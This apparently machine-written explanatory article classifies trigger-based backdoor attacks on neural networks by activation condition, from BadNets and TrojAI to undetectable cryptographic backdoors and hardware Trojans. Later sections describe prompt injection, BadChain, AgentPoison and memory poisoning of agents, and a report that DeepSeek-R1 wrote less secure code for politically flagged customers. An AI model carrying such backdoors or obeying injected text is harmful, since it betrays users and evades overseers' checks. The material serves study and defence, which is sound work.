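# Trigger-based attacks on deep neural networks and how they are classified by activation condition

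## What a trigger is and how a triggered attack works

In a trigger-based attack on a deep neural network, an attacker tampers with the network, or with the software or hardware that runs it, so that it works normally until a chosen condition holds and then does what the attacker wants. In the textbook case, a traffic-sign classifier recognises stop signs but reports a speed limit when a yellow sticker is on the sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built this classifier in *BadNets* (2017). Researchers call the planted link between the condition and the misbehaviour a backdoor or, in many papers, a Trojan. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues credit Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Li, Hua and colleagues, in *DeepPayload* (2021), trace the general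 idea further back, to attacks on spam filters and network intrusion detectors.

### How a network is trained and used

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier passes the pixel values of a picture through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

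Training sets the network's weights using a collection of labelled pictures. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. The weights then usually stay fixed while the network classifies new pictures. The buyer or user typically judges the network by its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled pictures kept out of training.

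An attacker can exploit both training and validation. The training loss depends only on the pictures and their labels, so learning a pattern that an attacker planted in them lowers the loss just as well as learning a real one. A validation set reveals only the faults that its pictures provoke. If none of them has a yellow sticker, the accuracy doesn't measure how the network responds to stickers.

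### The parts of the attack

Insertion means planting the backdoor. The trigger is whatever later sets it off, such as a sticker. The payload is the planted behaviour, and the activation condition is the rule that determines whether that behaviour appears.

A trigger is distinct from its activation condition, because the same trigger can be used with different conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built thousands of backdoored models to test detectors. The same coloured polygon changed the answer on any picture in some of the programme's image models, but only on pictures of one class in others. To create the narrower condition, the team also put the polygon on pictures of other classes during training, so that the polygon alone would not be enough to change the answer.

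Payloads vary as much as triggers do. The programme's object detectors could miss a single zebra with a patch on it while still detecting the rest of the herd. One of its language models answered the user's question correctly and then produced an advertisement for a fictional product.

### BadNets, step by step

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user fixes the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if the accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the fixed architecture rules that out. The trainer therefore has to find weights that make the ordinary network both classify clean inputs accurately and respond to the trigger.

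BadNets first tested its attack on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in the original images, so they never contain the trigger by accident. Across attacks covering all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the stamped digits did not receive the attacker's label.

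The traffic-sign attack used 8,612 pictures of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. It went like this:

1. They chose a trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower.
2. They copied some of the training pictures and pasted the trigger onto the lower part of the sign, scaled to the sign's size.
3. They labelled the stamped stop signs "speed limit" and added them to the training set.
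4. They trained a standard detection network on the mixture, with no change to its architecture.

The table gives the results as percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs (those that do not meet the activation condition) that the network handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
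|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Attack success rate (stop read as speed limit) | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The attack clearly worked, but it was a little easier to notice than the averages suggest. The paper's introduction reports a loss of clean accuracy below 1%. That holds for the square and flower triggers, but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A user who checked the accuracy of each class might have become suspicious.

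Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but not how often it does.

A second version of the attack made the network assign any stickered sign to a random wrong class, and accuracy on stickered signs dropped to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor had an accuracy of 82.0% on stickered signs and 90.0% on signs without the sticker. So the sticker lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the drop.

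Many users download a trained network and adapt it to a related task, which takes much less work than starting over. Gu and colleagues did this with a backdoored network trained on US signs. They kept the convolutional layers (the early part, which picks out visual features) and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean Swedish signs to 61.6% on signs with the sticker, a drop of about 13 points. The accuracy of a network adapted in the same way from a US model without a backdoor fell 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

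The sticker still caused errors, though the network classified most stickered signs correctly. The experiment did not test whether the sticker could still force a label of the attacker's choosing. The sticker caused more errors when the attackers had beforehand multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to it. With a factor of 20, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on stickered ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened attack.

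### Why training learns the link

During training, the stamped stop signs are labeled "speed limit", even though their octagonal shape, red paint and letters go with the label "stop" in every clean stop sign in the set. The yellow square is the only feature that distinguishes the stamped signs from the clean ones. It always appears with the label "speed limit", so it predicts that label more reliably than anything else in the image. Weights that respond to the square remove the error on all the stamped pictures and add almost no error on clean pictures, which have no square.

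In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that only detected the trigger. In the sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present. Retraining for Swedish signs did not change that layer, which explains why the backdoor survived.

Other work helps explain why so few stamped pictures are enough. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) found that a network can memorise a single predictive pattern for a whole class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) points to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest predictive features before complex ones. A flat yellow square is a very simple feature. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) bases its defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. It argues that without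 some such assumption, the distinction between a trigger and a naturally occurring feature is largely artificial.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the mechanism exactly for a very small model. Their data are two clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger) and flips their labels. They ask how large α must be for a given π.

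For a linear classifier, the trigger strength α must grow as π^(-1/2) as the poisoned fraction π shrinks, so with a hundred times fewer poisoned points, the trigger must be ten times stronger. If the classifier also has one squared term that can align with the trigger's direction, that term becomes a trigger detector. α then need only grow as π^(-1/4), and the same hundredfold reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is negligible for small π.

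The model is a single neuron on Gaussian data, and the exact result takes the alignment between the squared term and the trigger as given. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything by gradient descent, that alignment reached 0.6 to 0.95 of its maximum. In their experiments on three standard image sets, a neural network that learned its own features also needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction than one with frozen features. The result is also consistent with *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of image triggers, which found that trigger size mattered more to attack success than the share of poisoned images did.

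### From a stamped image to a general rule

Pasting a patch onto a picture has a simple formula:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the stamped image. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 40 in the original image and 250 in the pattern, it stays at 40 when m is 0 and becomes 250 when m is 1. When m is 0.2, it becomes 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 250 = 82, a faint tint that a viewer could miss.

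Stamping is one example of a trigger-insertion function, the term *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses for any procedure that turns a clean input into a triggered one. The paper also distinguishes dirty-label attacks such as BadNets, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, from clean-label attacks, in which the labels stay correct and the network has to learn the trigger without an obvious contradiction in the data.

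All of this assumes that the trigger is in the input. It need not be. A more general form is:

output = payload, if c(x, s) = 1
output = normal output, if c(x, s) = 0

The function c is the activation condition, x is the input, and s is everything outside the input, including the date, the state of the model (such as whether it has been compressed), and the hardware it runs on. In BadNets, c depends only on x, and Gu and colleagues describe it as a secret property of the input that is either 1 or 0. If c depends only on the date, every input produces the payload once that date arrives, so examining the inputs will not reveal a trigger.

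*DeepPayload* defines a backdoor more narrowly and strictly, as a hidden pattern that produces the attacker's output "if and only if" a specific trigger is in the input. This definition suits the method Li and colleagues used, which is close to a literal if-statement. They took finished models of the kind shipped in phone apps and, without retraining them, attached a small separate detector and a switch that replaces the model's answer when the detector finds the trigger.

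Even so, "if and only if" holds only roughly. Li and colleagues tested the detector on photographs from 30 people, with an alert icon on a phone screen as the trigger. It detected 89.3% of the triggered photographs, and 97.4% of its alarms were correct. When the trigger was a handwritten letter T, it detected only 58.1%. Adding the detector to five well-known image models lowered their clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points, because it sometimes fired on clean pictures. The 93.5% "success rate" in the abstract matches the detector's overall accuracy, which also counts clean photographs correctly left alone, so the figure comparable to an attack success rate is 89.3%. The condition c(x, s) is therefore best read as the attacker's intended rule, and clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how closely the system follows it.

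NIST's glossary defines the attack differently. In what it calls a *backdoor poisoning attack*, the attacker must poison the model, and the behaviour must respond to a pattern in the input. The branch that *DeepPayload* adds to a model does respond to such a pattern, but it arguably isn't poisoning, since nobody interfered with training. A backdoor triggered by a date doesn't meet the input-pattern requirement.

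NIST's broader entry, *trojan*, covers any malicious modification that alters a model's function "upon a signal from an attacker", and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. A date does not fit this definition well, because nobody sends it. Rarity helps an attacker stay hidden, but the general form does not require it, so a condition that holds every Monday can also be a trigger.

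### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a training set has 50,000 pictures of signs in ten classes. The attacker stamps the trigger on 500 of them (1%), all from classes other than "speed limit", and relabels them "speed limit". The test set has 10,000 clean pictures, 1,000 per class.

The backdoored network correctly classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 test pictures when they don't have the stamp, a clean accuracy of 94.0%. A network without the backdoor correctly classifies 9,430, or 94.3%. Few users would find this difference suspicious.

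To measure the attack success rate, the tester removes the 1,000 speed-limit signs from the test pictures, since "speed limit" is already the right answer for them, and stamps the trigger on the remaining 9,000. The backdoored network labels 8,730 of these "speed limit", so the rate is 97.0%.

Leaving out the real speed-limit signs matters most when the attack is weak or absent. Suppose a network that has not been attacked mistakes 90 of the 9,000 stamped pictures for speed-limit signs, which is 1.0%. If the 1,000 real speed-limit signs are included and the network correctly recognises 950 of them, the apparent success rate rises to 1,040 out of 10,000, or 10.4%. Papers also differ in which inputs they count. Seddik and Seddik count only triggered inputs from the one class that the attacker set out to change, so comparing two papers requires checking the denominators.

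### Routes of insertion

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to insert a triggered behaviour. Reese and colleagues distinguish it from two other routes, changing the weights directly and altering the architecture, for instance through a malicious activation function or pooling layer. A fourth route is through software. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, and the dishonest trainer in BadNets could change the training procedure as well as the data. A fifth is through hardware, where the malicious change sits in the circuit that runs the network. The route does not determine the activation condition. An attacker could poison the training set so that the network responds to the yellow square, or graft on a detector for yellow squares as in *DeepPayload*, and the condition would be "sticker present" either way. In TrojAI,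 data poisoning alone produced some image models that reacted to a polygon and others that reacted to a colour filter over the whole picture.

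## How triggered behaviour differs from adversarial examples

A network that nobody has tampered with can also fail badly on slightly altered inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely visible change to a picture could make an image classifier give the wrong label (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Like a triggered input, it makes an otherwise accurate network fail when an attacker wants it to, and papers sometimes use the same terms for both.

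### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

The attacker starts with a finished network, a picture x and its correct label y, and searches for a small change d that raises the network's loss as much as possible:

maximise J(θ, x + d, y), with every entry of d between -ε and ε

J is the loss function, θ the weights, and ε the most any pixel may change. Training adjusts the weights to lower J, whereas the search leaves them fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer maximises the probability of that answer instead.

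Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

d = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

They argue that such small changes suffice because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a neuron adds up 150,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01. If every input moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.03.

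One test used handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changed each pixel by at most 0.25 (ε = 0.25). A network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares an ordinary adversarial example with a triggered input of the BadNets kind.

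| | Adversarial example | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker change the system beforehand? | No | Yes |
| Who chose the pattern, and when? | A search computed it from the finished network | The attacker picked it before training |
| Does one pattern work on most inputs? | Usually not | Yes |
| Does the attacker need the model at the time of use? | Usually, or a similar model to search on | No |
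| What would repair mean? | Making the network resist small changes in general | Removing the planted link |

An attacker who inserts a trigger through training can choose its pattern. Gu and colleagues could use a square, a bomb or a flower because training would associate whichever they picked with the new label. An attacker using adversarial examples has to find a pattern that the network's existing weights respond to.

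Repair differs because an adversarial example exploits a weakness of ordinary training, so there is usually no sound earlier version of the network to restore. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates as two nested problems, finding the most damaging small change to the input and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler version and cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work finding that it has little effect on them, and points out that a trigger can be much larger than the small changes it protects against.

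### Patterns that work on most inputs without insertion

A single adversarial pattern can work on many pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for one perturbation d that would change the label of most pictures. The algorithm goes through a collection of pictures, and whenever the current d fails to change a picture's label, it adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back within the size limit.

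One pattern per network changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation pictures, depending on the network. No pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels on each of five other networks. An attacker could therefore prepare the pattern in advance and use it without access to the target network.

They did not choose the wrong labels, though. Most altered pictures were classified into a few "dominant" classes that the algorithm happened to find. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) removed this limitation by using a visible patch, which they optimised to produce a chosen label across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once a printed patch lay beside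 the banana.

Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch is not a backdoor attack because they never changed the networks, although it looks like the sticker attack in BadNets and *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) calls it a backdoor attack. They could disguise the patch with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign while keeping much of its effect, so an adversarial attacker can partly control how the pattern looks.

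Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same with words. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues link this to biases the model had learned from its training data.

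Strings called "universal adversarial triggers" work on most inputs, but they are adversarial examples because nobody planted the model's response to them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still uses the name and describes a search for more natural-sounding strings, since simple filters can catch nonsense.

Universal perturbations are like backdoors in that one pattern works on most inputs and the attacker doesn't need access to the model when using it. Unlike backdoors, they don't have to be inserted into the model, and they also differ in how they respond to repair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on pictures containing universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for it. The new perturbation still changed 76.2% of the predicted labels, compared with 93.7% before the further training.

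### Insertion without a trigger

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tampers with training so that the network gets one particular input wrong. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, so neither an adversarial example nor a trigger would help.

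They tested the idea on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. To make it mistake one particular fish for a dog, they altered a dog photograph imperceptibly so that the network's late layers represented it almost as they represented the fish. A human labeller would still correctly label the photograph a dog. When the last layer learned to classify it as a dog, the boundary between the classes shifted so that the network classified the fish as a dog too.

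The attack succeeded with one altered photograph in all 1,099 trials, each aimed at a different picture, and average accuracy on the test pictures fell by only 0.2%. This 100% success rate depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801). When all the layers of a different network were retrained, attacks using 50 altered pictures succeeded up to 60% of the time.

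The planted error occurs on only one photograph. The attacker has no sticker or phrase that would cause the same error when added to another picture, so the attack has a payload but no reusable trigger.

### Instructions and links outside the weights

The distinction is even harder to draw for language models because their input can contain instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into text that the model will read, such as a command on a web page to forward the user's emails. The attacker can do this while the model is in use, without having changed the model beforehand. The instruction has to describe the payload in some form, whereas a backdoor trigger can be an unrelated word because the payload is already in the model.

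An attacker can also use the prompt to link a trigger to a payload. *BadChain* (2024) targets chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples that show the model how to reason step by step. The attacker adds the trigger and a malicious reasoning step to some of these examples. When the trigger appears in a later question, the model tends to add the same step. The attack needs no access to the training data or the weights, and its average success rate was 76.6% on Llama2 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

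*AgentPoison* (2024) plants the link between trigger and behaviour in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent turns each query into a list of numbers and retrieves stored records with similar numbers. The attacker adds malicious records and optimises a trigger so that queries containing it retrieve those records. The attack therefore combines the insertion step of a backdoor with the kind of optimisation used to find adversarial examples.

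Prompt injection can become a form of insertion if the system stores what it reads. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attacker who tampers with a tool result in one session. The agent may save the poisoned text to memory and retrieve it in later sessions, even though the attacker changes none of the requests or tool results in those sessions.

In the general form c(x, s), the tampered examples and records belong to s, the state outside the input. Deleting them removes the link without retraining. These are trigger-based attacks on the system around the model, although a strict definition of a backdoor would require the link to be in the network.

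### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

If insertion is what matters, it would help to recognise it from the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that this requires some assumption about the data or the attack. The argument starts from the classical methods for finding poisoned data, which rely on knowing what clean data look like, for example that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

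The paper supports the argument with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. Hats occur in ImageNet, and every label was correct, so a detector would have to treat a plausible feature as an attack. In the second, they changed no training data, and adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make a network predict "tennis ball".

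The paper defines a feature as any function that gives 1 for some inputs and 0 for others, so a trigger detector counts as a feature just as a detector of cat ears does. A feature's strength is how much the network's output on inputs with that feature changes when the training set gains one more example of it. The paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature. It argues that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

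That is a sensible choice for a defence, but it doesn't show whether a feature is natural or planted. A very strong natural feature would look like a backdoor, and the defender could miss a weak planted one. The argument also assumes that the defender has only the finished dataset. Someone with the original pictures could compare the two versions and find the hats.

### Backdoors that a slight change activates

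In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a planted backdoor can produce triggered inputs that look just like adversarial examples. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell customers guaranteed approval by telling them how to slightly change the amount they request.

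The classifier h outputs 1 or -1, and the attacker has a secret key. For any input x, the attacker can use the key to compute a nearby input x' for which h(x') = -h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the classifier's size can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier.

One construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished classifier, and the checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, but an attacker with the key can add one, which makes the checker change the classifier's answer.

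The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help to make a new one. However, the construction does not hide the checker from someone who can read the network's code.

Another construction remains hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and the last layer is trained on the data. The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret vector, then trains the last layer without tampering. Adding that vector to any input reverses the network's answer.

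Like much of post-quantum cryptography, this proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. The result also doesn't cover deep networks that learn all their layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

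They give four differences between these backdoors and natural adversarial examples:

- An attacker can plant the backdoor even if the honest training method produces networks with no adversarial examples.
- Only someone with the key can use it, whereas anyone can search for a natural adversarial example.
- The attacker can plant it while following the prescribed training procedure, by tampering only with the random numbers.
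- The change to the input can be far smaller. For an input with d numbers, it is about d^ε, where ε is now a small exponent, compared with about √d for a natural adversarial example. With a million numbers and an exponent of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 4 compared with 1,000.

The first difference is a problem for certifying that a network resists adversarial examples, because a backdoored network could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one and still have an adversarial example near every input.

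One proposed repair works on both natural and planted weaknesses. The user averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the user can't keep raising the noise in response because too much makes the classifier useless.

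### "Natural backdoors" in normally trained models

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without requiring that someone planted it. Similarly, a software bug can be exploitable whether or not a programmer put it there deliberately. They say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs but a single transformation makes it misclassify most inputs of some class as a chosen wrong class, while people still recognise the transformed inputs correctly. The transformation can be a fixed patch or a rule that places different patches on different pictures.

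*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search of 56 downloaded, normally trained models for counterparts of 20 published backdoor attacks. The search found 315 counterparts, with at least one in every model. A VGG16 image classifier assigned 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to one class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. Adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse a film-review classifier's verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

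Tao and colleagues distinguish the triggers they found in untampered networks from universal perturbations, which change pixels only slightly and have no chosen target class. The distinction works less well for adversarial patches, which are visible and have a target class. Tao and colleagues found their VGG16 patch by optimising its shape and colours against an untampered network, much as Brown and colleagues had done, so it is an adversarial patch.

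A detector that reconstructs triggers by a similar search may find one in a model that nobody attacked. Tao and colleagues attribute these natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Retraining removed the ones they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Conditional misbehaviour can also appear without anyone searching for a pattern. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, and used another language model to rate the security of the code. The second model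 identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without the added details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

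The Tibet result is a much smaller effect than the refusals, and weaker evidence than it may appear. Fifty tasks run five times give 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, it is about 48. If the responses are independent, a single comparison would show a gap this large by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike made many comparisons. It reports statistically significant effects for several details, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't give the test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

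CrowdStrike calls the details "trigger words", but thinks it unlikely that anyone deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, and that the model came to associate certain groups with negative traits. The worse code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this.

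The size of the effect can't establish whether someone planted it. A planted backdoor usually produces a much sharper change, but an attacker could deliberately make one weak and unreliable. Better evidence would be training examples that pair Tibet with flawed code, instructions to create such examples, or an earlier version of the model that lacked the effect before someone added them. A lack of such evidence would not rule out a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for at least some simple networks, even the full weights and training data can fail to reveal one.

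Proof that the behaviour was intended would make it a backdoor with a semantic trigger, one that is part of the content's ordinary meaning. A programmer in Tibet would face the same risk from the code either way, but investigators would need to search more widely. A side effect of political training should mostly involve political subjects, whereas someone who planted one backdoor could have planted others with unrelated triggers. DeepSeek could remove planted examples, but to correct a side effect it would have to revise the political training that caused it.

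## Where attack taxonomies place triggered attacks

Most taxonomies of attacks on neural networks classify them by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge or goals. A taxonomy from circuit security also classifies attacks by what triggers them, which makes it the closest existing thing to a list of activation conditions.

### The activation branch for circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Any of the several companies that usually work on a chip before it reaches the buyer could insert one, including design houses, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and the factory. Trust-Hub is a website where hardware-security researchers share test circuits that contain Trojans. Its *Trojan Taxonomy* describes a Trojan by six attributes: when it was inserted, at what level of the design, how it activates, its effect, its location on the chip, and physical characteristics such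 as its size.

The activation attribute has these branches:

- Always on: the Trojan starts working as soon as the chip has power.
- Triggered internally: the Trojan responds to time, for instance by starting after a certain period, or to a physical condition such as a specific temperature.
- Triggered externally: the Trojan responds to what a user enters or to the output of another component.

An always-on Trojan has no trigger, since c is 1 from the start. Similarly, training a coding model to put flaws into everything it writes would be sabotage but not a trigger-based attack.

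The division into internal and external triggers reflects what access the attacker needs after the chip has shipped. An external trigger requires the attacker to get a certain input to the chip or wait for somebody else to enter it, while an internal trigger requires nothing more from the attacker.

In the notation c(x, s), user input belongs to x, while time and temperature belong to s. Another component's output can belong to either, depending on where one draws the system boundary. If a chip receives pictures from a camera module, the module's output is an input to the chip but an internal signal of the whole device.

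### From circuits to networks

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compares backdoored networks with tampered circuits. In its example, a company buys a finished face-recognition network for access control. The vendor has secretly trained the network to recognise a spy's face as that of someone with legitimate access. The company tests the network on the faces of people who should get in, which don't include the spy's, so the network passes.

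Liu and colleagues point to two similarities between Trojans in neural networks and hardware Trojans. In both cases, the tampered product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, so testing is a poor way to find the Trojan. The Trojan also activates only under rare conditions, and the product then behaves very differently from an untampered one.

They also give two differences that make the buyer's position worse. Users expect a network to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. A chip tester may have a "golden chip", a trusted copy to compare with the suspect one, but a company that buys a network because it can't build its own has nothing to compare it with.

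In one demonstration, the legitimate inputs were handwritten digits and the triggers were pictures of a printed 4. The whole picture was the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to stamp a pattern onto a digit. These triggers activated the Trojan more than 99% of the time.

However, the analogy covered less than the Trust-Hub tree does. Of the tree's four kinds of trigger, only user input clearly fits, because Liu and colleagues define a trigger as an input from a different distribution than the legitimate data, which excludes time and temperature. They also assume that the Trojan is in the network's weights, and leave Trojans in its hardware or structure to existing methods of detecting tampered circuits.

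Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write that existing taxonomies classified attacks on networks by the phase in which the attack begins, the attacker's goal, its scope (whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer), and the attacker's knowledge. These taxonomies included only two phases, training and application. Clements and Lao added a production phase between them, in which a factory or supplier turns a trained network into a chip.

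They place their own attack, which they tested on handwritten digits, in this new phase. They call it a grey-box attack because an attacker at the factory can read the architecture and weights from the chip design but doesn't have the training or test data.

Clements and Lao describe a hardware Trojan by its trigger and its payload, as circuit researchers usually do, but none of the four headings in their expanded taxonomy records the trigger. In their own attack, the attacker chooses a trigger picture, and the altered circuit in one layer responds to the values that the previous layer computes from it. The trigger is therefore both user input to the chip and component output inside it, and Trust-Hub has a category for each. The four headings might not distinguish this attack from one triggered by the chip reaching 60 degrees.

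### What machine-learning taxonomies divide by

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It puts most backdoors under integrity violations, where the attacker's goal is to make the system give wrong results. The other goals are to make the system unavailable, extract private information and, for generative systems, get around restrictions on their use.

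They then divide backdoors by how the attacker plants them, either through data poisoning or through model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's weights. Model poisoning is a particular risk in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. A participant can plant a backdoor by sending a malicious change. This backdoor is classified as model poisoning even if it responds to the same sticker as one planted through poisoned data.

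The boundary between the headings isn't entirely consistent. *Architectural backdoors*, which depend on changes to the network's structure, appear in NIST's section on backdoor poisoning instead of the one on model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues also write that, for predictive systems, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This fits BadNets well but not every backdoor in their taxonomy, since they note that an attacker can also mount one through the source code, and that a participant in federated learning can do so through the model.

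MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, takes a different approach in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS has separate entries for planting a backdoor and activating it. For planting, *Poison Training Data* (technique AML.T0020) covers changes to the data or labels, and *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018) covers changes to the weights or architecture, as well as malware hidden in the model. *Insert Backdoor Trigger* (AML.T0043.004), which ATLAS lists under crafted adversarial data, covers activation.

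MITRE has only one entry for activation, however, in which the adversary adds a "perceptual trigger" to the data the model processes. MITRE adds that people may be unable to perceive the trigger, so "perceptual" presumably refers to what the model takes in. This covers a sticker or a faint tint, but not a date or a change to the model itself. Hidden malware that runs when someone loads the model also has an activation condition, but MITRE mentions this only under planting.

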